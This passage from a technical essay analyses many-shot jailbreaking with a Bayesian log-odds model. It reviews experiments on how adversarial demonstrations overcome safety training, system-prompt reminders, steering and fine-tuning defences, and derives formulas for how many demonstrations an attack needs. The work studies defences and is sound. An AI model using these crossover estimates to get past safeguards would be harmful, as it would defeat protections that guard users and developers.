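The first term doesn't depend on N and equals −a in the log-odds sum. In the second term, q × ln(P₁/P₂) is the same for every demonstration, so it equals d. The log odds between the concepts therefore grow linearly with the number of demonstrations. This assumes that every demonstration carries the same evidence, as Arora and colleagues do explicitly by treating the examples as identical.

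The probability of an unwanted reply can't exceed P₁, because it is the average of P₁ and P₂ weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two concepts. In the example with swapped labels, the prior was 1%, P₁ was 90% and P₂ was 10%. With q equal to 1, the chance that the model predicts a swapped label is 11% before any examples, 17% after one, 46% after two, 80% after three and 89% after four. It then levels off just below 90%, even though the log odds for the swapped rule keep rising by 2.2 nats per example.

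### How well the curves fit

Arora and colleagues compared their curve with the two from Anil and colleagues and with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of N. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on two reasoning benchmarks, three sets of personality questions and a many-shot jailbreaking dataset based on HarmBench. For each model and dataset, they filled the context window with demonstrations and recorded the probability of the relevant part of each reply. They left out the last 10% of the window, where many models got worse.

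Each error below is the typical gap between a fitted curve and the measured probabilities, divided by the average probability. An error of 0.16 means the curve is typically off by 16% of the average.

| Model | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.2234 | 0.2186 | 0.2186 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.2898 | 0.2911 | 0.2881 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.1595 | 0.1875 | 0.1532 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1385 | 0.1429 | 0.1363 |
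| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1705 | 0.1719 | 0.1682 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0690 | 0.0695 | 0.0672 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0886 | 0.0912 | 0.0878 |
| Average | 0.1628 | 0.1675 | 0.1599 |

Most of the differences between curves aren't statistically significant, including the one between the Bayesian curve and the power law. The Bayesian curve differs significantly only from the logistic one, which fits slightly better. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian account is compatible with how language models behave, but say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

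The Bayesian curve predicted better in a controlled setting. The researchers trained small transformers on the artificial GINC data, fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, and used it to predict the remaining 95%. The Bayesian curve's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law, 0.081 for the logistic curve and 0.114 for the bounded power law. But the GINC data actually come from a small set of hidden concepts, so a Bayesian formula should work best under these conditions.

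### Does training change only the prior?

The Bayesian curve has separate terms for the prior and for how well the model has learned each concept, so fitting it can show which of them training affects. Arora and colleagues fitted it to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the Instruct model, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Instruct version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations the posterior probability of that behaviour levelled off near its maximum in both versions. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not how well the model had learned the task.

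This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found in Claude 2.0. A lower prior for the unwanted concept plays a similar role to a higher intercept, and unchanged knowledge of the task to an unchanged exponent. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different models and formulas.

The experiments on artificial data are less clear-cut. Arora and colleagues trained transformers on five hidden processes, then fine-tuned them on data from one. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, which shifted abruptly towards that process. Larger transformers needed more data before the prior shifted. With enough fine-tuning, the transformers also gave lower probabilities to text from the other four processes even when the context had identified the process, which is a loss of knowledge as well as a change of prior.

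The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two outputs. It changed the transformers' knowledge of all five processes, including the favoured one, and every curve fitted worse as training went on. So even in this simple setting, whether training affects only the prior depends on the method and amount of training.

### Linear or logarithmic growth?

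The Bayesian curve and the power law fit the same data about equally well, but they imply very different values of d once there are many demonstrations. The difference is easiest to see for a yes-or-no question. If the probability of the unwanted answer is P, its NLL is −ln P and its log odds are ln(P/(1 − P)). In terms of the NLL, this is

log odds = −ln(e^NLL − 1).

When the NLL is small, e^NLL − 1 is almost equal to the NLL itself. If the NLL follows the power law with K = 0, then

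log odds ≈ α ln N − ln C.

The log odds grow with the logarithm of N, and the Nth demonstration adds only about α/N nats. With C = 2 and α = 1, for example, the log odds are 1.5 nats after 10 demonstrations, 3.9 after 100 and 6.2 after 1,000. In the linear sum, where each demonstration adds a constant d, going from 10 to 100 demonstrations with d = 0.5 would add 45 nats instead of 2.4.

This step from the power law to the log odds is an inference that Anil and colleagues don't make. It agrees with the Claude 2.0 figures for deception, where each doubling added roughly the same amount. The logistic curve also supports it, because its simplest form, running from 0 to 1, gives odds of (N/N₀)^α, so the log odds are again a multiple of ln N plus a constant. That curve had the lowest average error in Arora and colleagues' comparison, though they let its height and floor vary, and the advantage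 was small.

The effect of training also depends on the shape of the curve. In the earlier example, where d was half a nat, an attacker needed only about 14 extra demonstrations after training made the unwanted concept a thousand times less likely. With logarithmic growth and α = 1, the same training would move the crossover from 42 demonstrations to 42,000. Anil and colleagues likewise say that, under the power law, a higher intercept exponentially increases the number of demonstrations required.

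One feature of the data that limits the inference is the NLL's floor, K. If K is above zero, the probability of the unwanted answer levels off below 1 and its log odds stop growing. A K of 0.1 nats caps the probability at about 90% and the log odds at about 2.3. Such a cap wouldn't rule out the Bayesian account, in which the probability of an unwanted answer also has a ceiling while the log odds between the concepts keep rising. The Bayesian curve and the power law differ in how the NLL approaches its floor. In the Bayesian curve, each new demonstration eventually divides the remaining gap by a constant factor, while in the power law it takes a tenfold increase in demonstrations to divide the gap by 10^α.

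The other limit is the length of the replies, because the NLL measures how unlikely one exact wording is. In Anil and colleagues' tests on requests for harmful help, the NLL stayed in the hundreds of nats with 64 demonstrations, even though Claude 2.0 was by then complying with 14% to 37% of requests, depending on the category. Most of that NLL reflects the difficulty of guessing the exact words, so the formula for a yes-or-no question can't convert it into the log odds of harmful behaviour as a whole.

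Averaging could also hide linear growth. If each demonstration adds half a nat of evidence for one group of questions and a hundredth of a nat for another, the average NLL falls quickly until the first group's NLL is near zero, then slowly, even though the evidence on each question grows linearly. If the rates vary widely across questions, the average can look much like a power law. A slow rise in success rates may likewise just mean that different requests have different crossover points.

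The fitting errors don't settle the matter either, because Arora and colleagues measured them on probabilities, where 99.9% and 99.999% are almost the same. In log odds they are 4.6 nats apart, and a reminder would have to make up that difference. A more direct test would track the log odds of individual yes-or-no questions as the number of demonstrations grows into the hundreds. Until someone runs that test, a constant d is best treated as one of several possibilities. Bigelow and colleagues, for example, modelled the evidence as growing in proportion to N^(1−α), which is between linear and logarithmic growth.

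### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery challenge the idea that training can only move the intercept. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. These included many-shot attacks followed by an appropriate reply, ordinary conversations, and some number puzzles meant to preserve in-context learning. They then measured the NLL of inappropriate replies with up to 48 demonstrations, using a context window of 8,192 tokens.

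On the dataset of insults, the slope of the line the researchers fitted went from −0.013 before training to +0.001 after it. A negative slope means more demonstrations make the inappropriate reply more likely, so after training the demonstrations had effectively stopped working. On one of the three datasets of harmful requests, the slope after training was +0.010, so further demonstrations made the harmful reply less likely. On another it was still negative, at −0.011. The researchers project that the attack would start to work on that dataset at about 256 demonstrations, which would need a context window about four times as long as the model's.

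Training also changed the model's own replies. With the maximum number of demonstrations, two other language models rated 3–4% of the original model's replies appropriate on the insults task, compared with 97–100% of the trained model's. On the three sets of harmful requests, the share rose from 54–79% to 96–99%.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and Instruct versions of this model and found that instruction tuning lowered only the prior. Ackerman and Panickssery started from the Instruct version and flattened the slope with a little extra training. The prior-only effect therefore reflects how Meta trained that model, not a limit on what training can do.

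A Bayesian can still explain this. The extra training data contained otherwise rare text in which a long series of bad replies ends in a good one. A model that has learned this pattern has a new concept, and adversarial demonstrations are evidence for that concept as well as for "a harmful assistant". If they fit the new concept better, d becomes negative. The training would then have changed what the demonstrations are evidence for, in addition to any change in the prior.

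Ackerman and Panickssery point to the variety of their training examples to explain why Anil and colleagues got a different result from similar training. Half of the examples replaced the standard speaker labels with unusual ones, and they report that without these the tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. The lengths may matter as well. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 demonstrations and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 and tested with up to 48, so the flat slopes they found come from lengths that the training had largely covered. The training did carry over to new requests, since two of their test sets came from sources they hadn't trained on, but it's unknown whether it would carry over to several hundred demonstrations.

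The extra training seems to have done little damage. The tuned model learned a new rule from examples as well as the original did, so the loss of in-context learning that Anil and colleagues worried about didn't appear on the one task that tested for it. The tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests. Its style changed, though, and in ordinary conversations the judges preferred the original model's replies more than half the time.

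### Removing role labels

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence that needs no training. When a user's message contains the special tokens that mark text as coming from the user or the assistant, the software running the model deletes them, so the demonstrations no longer look like the model's own earlier turns. On all three sets of harmful requests, this flattened the slope of the original model and raised the share of appropriate replies to 99% or 100%. On insults, the share rose from 3–4% to between 27% and 46%, but the slope stayed at −0.013.

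The result on insults agrees with an earlier one. Anil and colleagues replaced the standard role labels in their own insults task and found that the intercept changed but the slope stayed almost the same. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the flatter slopes come from requests for harmful help, which Anil and colleagues didn't use when they tested labels.

Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some of the benefit comes from the weakness of their model, which may not recognise that unfamiliar labels mark a conversation. A more capable model would probably do this better. Anil and colleagues examined a model's internal activations and found that, within a few demonstrations, it represented unrelated words used as labels much like the real labels. The defence might therefore delay the attack less on a stronger model. Combining the defence with the extra training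 gave the best results overall, with higher NLLs than either method alone on most of the datasets.

### Newer models

More recent models differ widely in how they respond to adversarial demonstrations. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,404 harmful requests with up to 128 demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of requests with no demonstrations, and its rate stayed low throughout. Google's Gemma-4-31B started at 22.4% and reached 68.3% with 16 harmless demonstrations followed by 48 harmful ones.

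For GPT-OSS-20B, then, d was close to zero over the range tested, so reminders would have had almost nothing to offset. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained it specifically to resist many-shot attacks, which would fit Ackerman and Panickssery's results, but they have no direct evidence of this. Gemma-4-31B shows that the problem persisted in models released in 2026. The study doesn't establish whether the evidence in Gemma grows linearly or logarithmically, because its statistical model uses the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and wasn't compared with alternatives.

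## Can a fixed number of reminders hold as the context grows?

The log-odds sum, dN − a − rR, weighs the evidence from N demonstrations against the initial log odds a and the R reminders. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (a + rR)/d.

If R is fixed, N* is finite, and each reminder raises it by r/d demonstrations. The term rR doesn't depend on N, so a fixed set of reminders has the same effect in the formula as a larger a, as if training had made the unwanted behaviour less likely from the start.

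### How the delay depends on the growth of evidence

We can't tell from the jailbreaking data whether d is constant. If f(N) is the total evidence from N demonstrations, the crossover comes when f(N) equals a + rR, for any f. Suppose that a is 6 nats and each reminder adds 4. The demonstrations must then supply 6 nats without a reminder, 10 with one and 26 with five. The table shows how many demonstrations that takes under three growth laws.

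| Evidence from N demonstrations | No reminder | One reminder | Five reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.2 × N | 30 | 50 | 130 |
| Square root: √N | 36 | 100 | 676 |
| Logarithmic: 2 × ln N | 20 | 148 | about 442,000 |

Each reminder adds 20 demonstrations to the crossover point if evidence grows linearly, but multiplies the crossover point by about 7.4 if evidence grows logarithmically. Under logarithmic growth, late demonstrations add so little evidence that many are needed to offset a reminder's 4 nats. The hundredth demonstration adds 0.2 nats under the linear law, about 0.05 under the square-root law and about 0.02 under the logarithmic law.

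In all three cases the reminder delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it, because the evidence grows without limit. A reminder could prevent it if the evidence had a ceiling. For example, if f(N) were 8N/(N + 10), it would reach 6 nats at 30 demonstrations but never 10, so one reminder would hold at any length. The curves fitted to jailbreaking data allow for such a ceiling, because a floor in the negative log-likelihood caps the log odds.

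The formula also assumes that a reminder subtracts r once and doesn't change d. A reminder might instead make later demonstrations less informative, for example by giving the model another explanation for a long run of bad examples. Halving d in the linear case would move the crossover from 30 to 60, and reducing d to zero would remove it. Ackerman and Panickssery used training to do something like this, flattening the slope on some of their datasets. It is unclear whether text in the context can do the same. Anil and colleagues measured only success rates for their written warnings, so we can't tell from their results whether the warnings had a large r or reduced d.

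### A proof that a long enough prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. They write a model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model reads anything. (This α is unrelated to the power-law exponent.) Any distribution can be split this way, for instance by sorting the sources of the training text into two groups. A prompt then changes the weights by Bayes' rule.

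To measure behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume a function that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one dimension, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it would write next. Their first theorem uses three more quantities:

- γ is a number below zero. The average score of P₋ never rises above γ, whatever the prompt.
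- β is a minimum amount of evidence per sentence, in nats. When text comes from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, however long the text already is.
- ε is the remaining distance from γ that the attacker will accept.

Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

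When α is small, ln(1/α) almost exactly equals a in the log-odds sum, and β corresponds to d, measured per sentence. The length is therefore a/d sentences, which brings the bad component to even odds, plus a margin because the attacker wants it to dominate almost completely.

The proof adds up evidence in the same way. Texts of n sentences drawn from P₋ have an average log ratio above βn, so at least one of them has a log ratio above βn. After that text, the weight of P₊ relative to P₋ is at most about e^(−βn)/α. The model's score differs from P₋'s by at most twice this ratio, and requiring the difference to be smaller than ε gives the formula.

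If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about five sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues also analyse a defence in which the software samples n replies and keeps the best one. By their Theorem 4, this adds ln(n)/β sentences, which is also 1.4 for a thousand samples.

The mixture requires very little, but the other conditions are more restrictive. P₋ has to score below γ after every possible prompt, including any reminder, so the theorem doesn't cover a bad speaker who sometimes follows a rule. The evidence per sentence also has to stay above β. Wolf and colleagues relax this condition in an appendix, where the evidence from the nth sentence may shrink in proportion to 1/n^η, with η below 1. The total still grows without limit, in proportion to n^(1−η), so a successful attack prompt still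 exists but has to be longer. An η of 0.5 gives the square-root law in the table above.

### A preset aligning prompt

Theorem 2 covers a fixed reminder directly. The context now begins with an aligning prompt, s₀, which has |s₀| sentences. The theorem needs three more symbols. β′ is an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence that text from P₊ gives in favour of P₊, so it corresponds to r. σ limits how much the evidence varies, with a variance below σ² per sentence. δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails because the aligning prompt happens to be unusually strong. A prompt of the following length is then enough to misalign the model:

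(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + (β′/β) × |s₀| + (σ/β) × √(|s₀|/δ) + 1.

(The printed theorem has δ in place of ε inside the brackets, but the proof uses ε.) The first term is the length from Theorem 1. The second, (β′/β) × |s₀|, is the rR/d of the crossover formula, with each sentence of the aligning prompt counted as one reminder. The square-root term allows for an unusually strong aligning prompt. The final 1 allows for one sentence at the start of the attack that may not carry its full evidence, as the theorem assumes all later sentences do.

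For ln(1/α) = 30, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1, β = 20, β′ = 30 and σ² = 50, the sufficient length is about 2 sentences without an aligning prompt, 21 with a ten-sentence aligning prompt and 164 with a hundred-sentence one. It grows roughly in proportion to the length of the aligning prompt, as in the linear case.

The theorem treats the aligning prompt as text sampled from P₊, which is what a well-behaved speaker would say. A system prompt that gives orders is a different kind of text, and training gives the system role special authority. Such a prompt could carry more evidence per sentence than β′ allows. It could also weaken the demonstrations that follow it, whereas the theorem assumes it does not.

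Both theorems give upper bounds on the prompt length an attacker needs, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, so shorter prompts may work. Theorem 2 therefore proves only that any delay from an aligning prompt is finite. Experiments are needed to show that there is a delay at all.

### Estimates from Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues looked for such a delay in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They couldn't extract the two components from a real model, so they used the chat model as P₊ and a copy fine-tuned on statements that conflict with agreeableness as P₋. They measured how strongly each new sentence distinguished the two, and estimated β at about 20, β′ at about 30 and σ² at about 50. With these values, each sentence of an aligning prompt adds about 1.5 sentences to the sufficient length. Elsewhere, they put the ratio of β′ to β between 2 and 3.

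Twenty nats is a lot of evidence for one sentence, equivalent to odds of nearly 500 million to one. Part of it may reflect wording more than behaviour, because two models with different writing styles are easy to distinguish by a single sentence, even if they express the same attitude.

The researchers then gave the chat model increasingly long text from the badly behaved copy and classified its replies by hand. The theory predicts that good behaviour falls along an S-shaped curve centred at ln(1/α)/β sentences. They estimated this ratio at 3 from a separate measurement, and the model's behaviour changed at a similar length. Adding a default aligning prompt, which served as a fixed reminder, delayed the change by only about one sentence. This delay was shorter than the bound allows, because even a one-sentence aligning prompt raises the sufficient length by more than two sentences.

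For the base model, the estimated β was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between replies, may lower α while raising β. This would fit the Bayesian account, because a well-behaved component that has become less likely to produce bad text is also easier to rule out once bad text appears. Training would then raise both a and d, so the crossover point, a/d, would rise less than if only a increased.

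### Instructions and copies of instructions

Reminders are often instructions, which don't fit Wolf and colleagues' picture of sampled text very well. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) models instructions separately and reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, a hidden task independently produces an instruction and each of N demonstrations. A task's weight after the whole context is its prior multiplied by one factor for the instruction and N factors for the demonstrations. An instruction that favours the wrong task therefore gives that task a fixed advantage, in nats, while the demonstrations keep adding evidence for the right one. The error shrinks exponentially in N, apart from any gap between the real model and the ideal Bayesian one. The "right" task here is whichever one the demonstrations show, even if it is the one a reminder is meant to prevent.

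Copying the same instruction next to every demonstration doesn't change this result. Tong and colleagues assume that the instruction is chosen once and then copied, so the copies add no new information. If a model treats reminders this way, five identical reminders count as one, and the last column of the growth table would hold only if each of the five reminders added new information.

If an instruction's penalty on the unwanted behaviour is finite, enough demonstrations can overcome it, even if the instruction is so incompatible with the behaviour that the two never occurred together in training. A strict Bayesian would give the behaviour a probability of zero under such an instruction, equivalent to an infinite r. Tong and colleagues assume instead that the model extends its probabilities smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones, which makes the penalty finite. This part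 of their argument depends on the assumption, since the training data alone don't determine how a model responds to a combination it has never seen.

Tong and colleagues tested a harmless case with Qwen3-235B-A22B. They gave the model up to 50 sums with correct answers but a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. At first, each extra sum could considerably change the probability the model gave to the correct digits, but the changes shrank as the examples established what the sign meant. When the wrong sign varied from one sum to the next, the changes stayed irregular even with many examples. The experiment fits the idea that consistent examples can overcome a misleading cue, but a misused symbol probably has much less authority than a developer's safety instruction.

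### Steering as a fixed offset

The closest thing to a measured crossover formula comes from the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues. Their model of the log odds is

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the strength of the steering. The letter a has a different meaning here from its meaning in the race formula: it is the number of nats that each unit of steering adds. The initial log odds are b, which corresponds to −a in the race formula. The constant γ sets the weight of the demonstrations, and 1 − α is the exponent of evidence growth, s. This exponent comes from the assumption that the evidence in the nth demonstration falls in proportion to n^(−α), which makes the total grow in proportion to N^(1−α). Setting the log odds to zero gives

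N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at 36 demonstrations without steering. Steering that subtracts 4 nats moves it to 100. Both figures match the square-root row of the table because steering enters the formula in the same place as a fixed reminder.

Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior. They assume that the model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations, and that its log odds for the concept rise linearly, with slope a, as the activations move along that direction. Adding m times the direction then shifts the log odds by am whatever the context contains, so the shift belongs with the prior rather than with the evidence from the context. A fixed number of reminders is part of the context, but once the reminders are in place, their contribution to the race formula doesn't change with N either.

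The main tests used five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two that expressed forms of moral nihilism. For each persona, the researchers fitted the four constants to the model's answers. They report that the correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

These results show that a fixed offset shifts the crossover by a predictable amount. They provide less evidence about long contexts, because the researchers tested predictions for new steering strengths, not for longer contexts, and used at most 128 demonstrations. The tests therefore don't show whether a formula fitted to short contexts can predict longer ones. The experiments also contained no reminders, so whether a reminder acts as a constant offset, as steering does, has yet to be shown.

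Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, while the smaller models often needed many more. If this reflects a larger γ, the same offset would delay that model's crossover by fewer demonstrations. Steering harder also couldn't by itself offset an ever-longer run of demonstrations, because at large strengths its effect on the log odds stopped being linear and the answers moved towards chance, even with very long contexts.

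### Removing the behaviour altogether

If the prior α were zero, reminders would not have to keep up with the accumulating evidence. In that case ln(1/α) is infinite, and Theorem 1 no longer guarantees a prompt of any length.

The variety of speakers in a chat model's training text already makes a zero prior hard to rely on. Tong and colleagues give another reason to doubt it. A model may be able to carry out a task it never learned as a whole if someone supplies a plan made of steps it did learn. The demonstrations then only have to identify a familiar subtask at each step, and the errors from the steps add up.

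They illustrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B to add six-digit numbers, then giving it seven-digit addition as the new task. When the plan consisted of operations the model had practised, the probability of a correct output stayed fairly steady from step to step. When the plan required seven-digit additions, the probability fluctuated more, and the model did worse than when it answered directly. The researchers supplied the plans, and the study didn't involve harmful behaviour. If the reasoning carries over, though, removing an unwanted behaviour as a whole would not be enough when a model can combine ordinary skills to produce it.

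### When a delay is long enough

A finite delay may be enough for a developer, because context windows are also finite. Wolf and colleagues note that limited prompt lengths may in theory act as guardrails, and that a better-aligned model requires a longer attack. A window of a million tokens holds about 2,860 demonstrations of 350 tokens each.

The next table shows how many reminders would be enough to outweigh the evidence until the context window is full, again with a = 6 and 4 nats per reminder. The calculation assumes that every reminder keeps its full weight and ignores the space that reminders take up.

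| Growth of evidence | 4,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.2 × N | 0 | 142 | 1,428 |
| Square root: √N | 0 | 12 | 41 |
| Logarithmic: 2 × ln N | 0 | 3 | 4 |

With logarithmic growth, a handful of reminders would be enough for any window likely soon, as long as they don't just repeat one another. With linear growth, a number that is safe for one window is far too small for a window ten times as long. A finite window also doesn't help if the crossover comes within a few sentences, as it did for Llama 2.

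The developer could instead limit how much text a user may send, but this would turn away people with long documents. Otherwise, the number of reminders has to rise with the size of the window. Under linear growth it has to rise almost in proportion, so the developer has to add reminders at a roughly constant rate.

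## Can reminders at a constant rate hold indefinitely?

If a developer adds ρ reminders for every demonstration, the context holds ρN reminders after N demonstrations. Putting ρN in place of R in the log-odds sum gives

log odds = −a + N(d − ρr).

If d is larger than ρr, each demonstration still brings the unwanted behaviour closer, and the crossover comes at N* = a/(d − ρr). If d is smaller than ρr, the log odds fall as the context grows and never reach zero. The length of the context therefore no longer decides the outcome. What matters is whether the rate of reminders exceeds a threshold:

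ρ* = d/r.

This formula is newly derived from the log-odds sum and depends on the same assumptions. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Bigelow and colleagues state it. The table uses the figures from the linear case above, with a = 6, d = 0.2 and r = 4.

| Reminders | Net nats per demonstration | Log odds after 100 demonstrations | Log odds after 1,000 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | +14 | +194 | 30 |
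| One per 40 demonstrations | +0.1 | +4 | +94 | 60 |
| One per 20 | 0 | −6 | −6 | never |
| One per 10 | −0.2 | −26 | −206 | never |

If the rate of reminders is below the threshold, the initial log odds, a, affect how long a model takes to show the unwanted behaviour, but they don't affect the threshold itself. Training that lowers d would reduce the rate of reminders a developer needs, while training that only makes the unwanted behaviour less likely at the start would not.

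A high enough average rate of reminders may not be sufficient, because the log odds keep rising between reminders. If a developer adds five reminders after every 100 demonstrations, the average is one per 20, but the model crosses over at the 30th demonstration, before any reminder arrives. With these figures, the first reminder has to come within 30 demonstrations (a/d).

A developer also needs a margin over the threshold, since real demonstrations vary in strength. Exactly at the threshold, random variation would eventually carry the log odds above zero. Suppose the net change per demonstration varies independently around its average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nat. By a standard result for random walks, the chance of the log odds ever crossing zero is then at most e^(−2μa), where μ is the average fall in nats per demonstration. This limit is 9% with one reminder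 per ten demonstrations and 0.07% with one per five.

### How much is a repeated reminder worth?

The threshold depends heavily on r. If repetition cuts r from 4 nats to 1, the threshold rises to one reminder per five demonstrations. A schedule of one reminder per ten demonstrations, which holds at any length when r is 4, then fails at the 60th demonstration.

For a Bayesian reader, a repeated reminder should carry less weight than the first. A reminder's weight is the log ratio of its probabilities under the safe-assistant and harmful-assistant concepts, given everything earlier in the context. Suppose the first reminder is 55 times as likely under the safe concept as under the harmful one, so it adds about 4 nats. Once it has appeared, a repeat is likely under either concept. If the second copy has a probability of 90% under the safe concept and 80% under the harmful one, it adds only ln(0.9/0.8),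 or about 0.12 nats.

A reader who knows that software inserts the reminder automatically should discount even the first copy. The software sends the same text whether the assistant is behaving well or badly, so the reminder is equally probable under both concepts and the log ratio is zero. An automatic reminder can still change a model's behaviour, because training teaches models to follow instructions. But repeating an instruction doesn't obviously add to its authority in the way that more evidence adds support for a concept, because the instruction is the same each time.

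If the weight of each new copy shrinks fast enough, reminders at a constant rate eventually fail, just as a fixed number would. For example, if the first reminder adds 4 nats and each later copy adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 8 nats. The demonstrations then outweigh the reminders by about the 70th demonstration, however often the developer repeats the reminder.

### Experiments on repetition

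Models sometimes give a repeated text far more weight than a Bayesian would. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations, one from a government source and the other from a social media user. Most models preferred the government's version, but repeating the user's table, with the same user named as the source, moved the answers by an average of 30 percentage points and reversed that preference. The shift was 34 points when the two copies named different users, but only 6 points when a single copy named both users.

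A Bayesian reader would give more weight to a second source than to a second copy from the same source, because only the second source is new evidence. The models did nearly the opposite, responding mainly to the repeated text. Telling them that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

This suggests that a second copy of a reminder could have a large effect. But the experiment compared only one copy with two, and a developer who adds reminders at a constant rate needs the hundredth copy to have an effect too.

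Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how repeated records of a failed call affect AI agents that use software tools. After a call fails, the software records both the call and the error message in the context. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this record made the model more likely to write the same failed call again, by 17.4 nats on average. A second copy of the record added 3.3 nats and a third only about 0.7, so each copy added roughly a fifth as much as the one before.

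These figures measure the probability of one exact string, which models can raise just by copying, so they may not apply to behaviour in general. Gumaan attributes 83% of the effect to the call's text being in the context and little to the error message's content. Still, we would expect this pattern if further repetitions of a text soon had little added effect.

The same study also tested a system prompt instruction not to repeat a failed call, which is close to a reminder. The instruction slightly raised the log probability of repeating the call, by 0.07 nats. If r is zero or negative, the threshold d/r doesn't exist, and no rate of reminders is high enough. At least in small models, replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong worked much better than the instruction, removing 76% of the unwanted effect.

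More copies of a word can even make it less likely to come next. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, placed up to 30 copies of a noun at the start of a prompt and measured the probability of that noun as the next word. When the prediction came directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies in the three models tested. When a clause came in between, the probability typically peaked early and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it averaged 22% after three copies and 6.5% after thirty. The average drop from each word's peak was clearly above zero in all 13 models tested, ranging from 14% to 73%.

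This result shows that the effect of repetition need not keep growing, and that a test of repeated reminders should measure the model's behaviour some distance after the last reminder. It doesn't show that reminders backfire, because a block of single words is very different from instructions spread through a long conversation.

A second copy can also help for reasons unrelated to evidence. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, gave seven commercial models each prompt twice in a row. When the models answered without written reasoning, this significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in none. The researchers explain that each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a second copy lets the model use information from the end of the prompt when it processes the start. Three copies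 did about as well as two on most tasks, but much better on two tasks that involved searching long lists. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made little difference.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt. In simulated conversations, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that five reminders kept a persona only slightly steadier than three, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

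### Does varied wording help?

In the Bayesian account, rewording each reminder to make it less predictable does not by itself add evidence. A new wording, however surprising, adds evidence only if it is more likely under one concept than under the other. If the same software produces the rewordings on the same schedule, a reader who knows this learns nothing new about the assistant from them.

Reminders are more likely to keep their weight if their content varies. Each one could cover a different kind of request or show the assistant refusing a new one. Such refusals resemble independent demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, so their weight may shrink more slowly than that of identical copies. But each refusal may be weak. If it offsets only one adversarial demonstration, r equals d, and the threshold is one refusal per demonstration. If both are the same length, refusals then take up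 half the context.

The available experiments give only indirect evidence. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024), which tests models that read both images and text, found that duplicating examples helped mainly on one task, while other tasks needed different examples. Schuster and colleagues found that naming a second source added only about 4 points to the effect of repetition, but the two tables were otherwise identical, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of rewording.

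Wang replaced the 30 copies of a noun with words of related meaning. In the four models tested, the noun then had a probability of only 1% to 3%, but the combined probability of its synonyms rose to between 10% and 32%. If reminders work similarly, varying their wording might strengthen the general idea instead of the single phrase that identical copies strengthen. That would suit a developer who cares about behaviour rather than exact words, but a result about nouns is weak evidence about safety instructions.

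None of these studies compares identical and varied reminders against a growing number of adversarial demonstrations. A direct test could hold the rate at one reminder per ten demonstrations and use identical copies, rewordings and new refusal examples in separate runs. Tracking the log odds of yes-or-no answers would show whether r shrinks for each kind of reminder.

### When evidence grows at different speeds

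The threshold d/r also assumes that both sides accumulate evidence linearly. Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence from demonstrations fits a power of N below 1, and reminders might follow a different power. Let the demonstrations supply γN^s nats, where γ is a coefficient and s an exponent, and let R reminders supply rR^t nats. At a constant rate,

log odds = −a + γN^s − r(ρN)^t.

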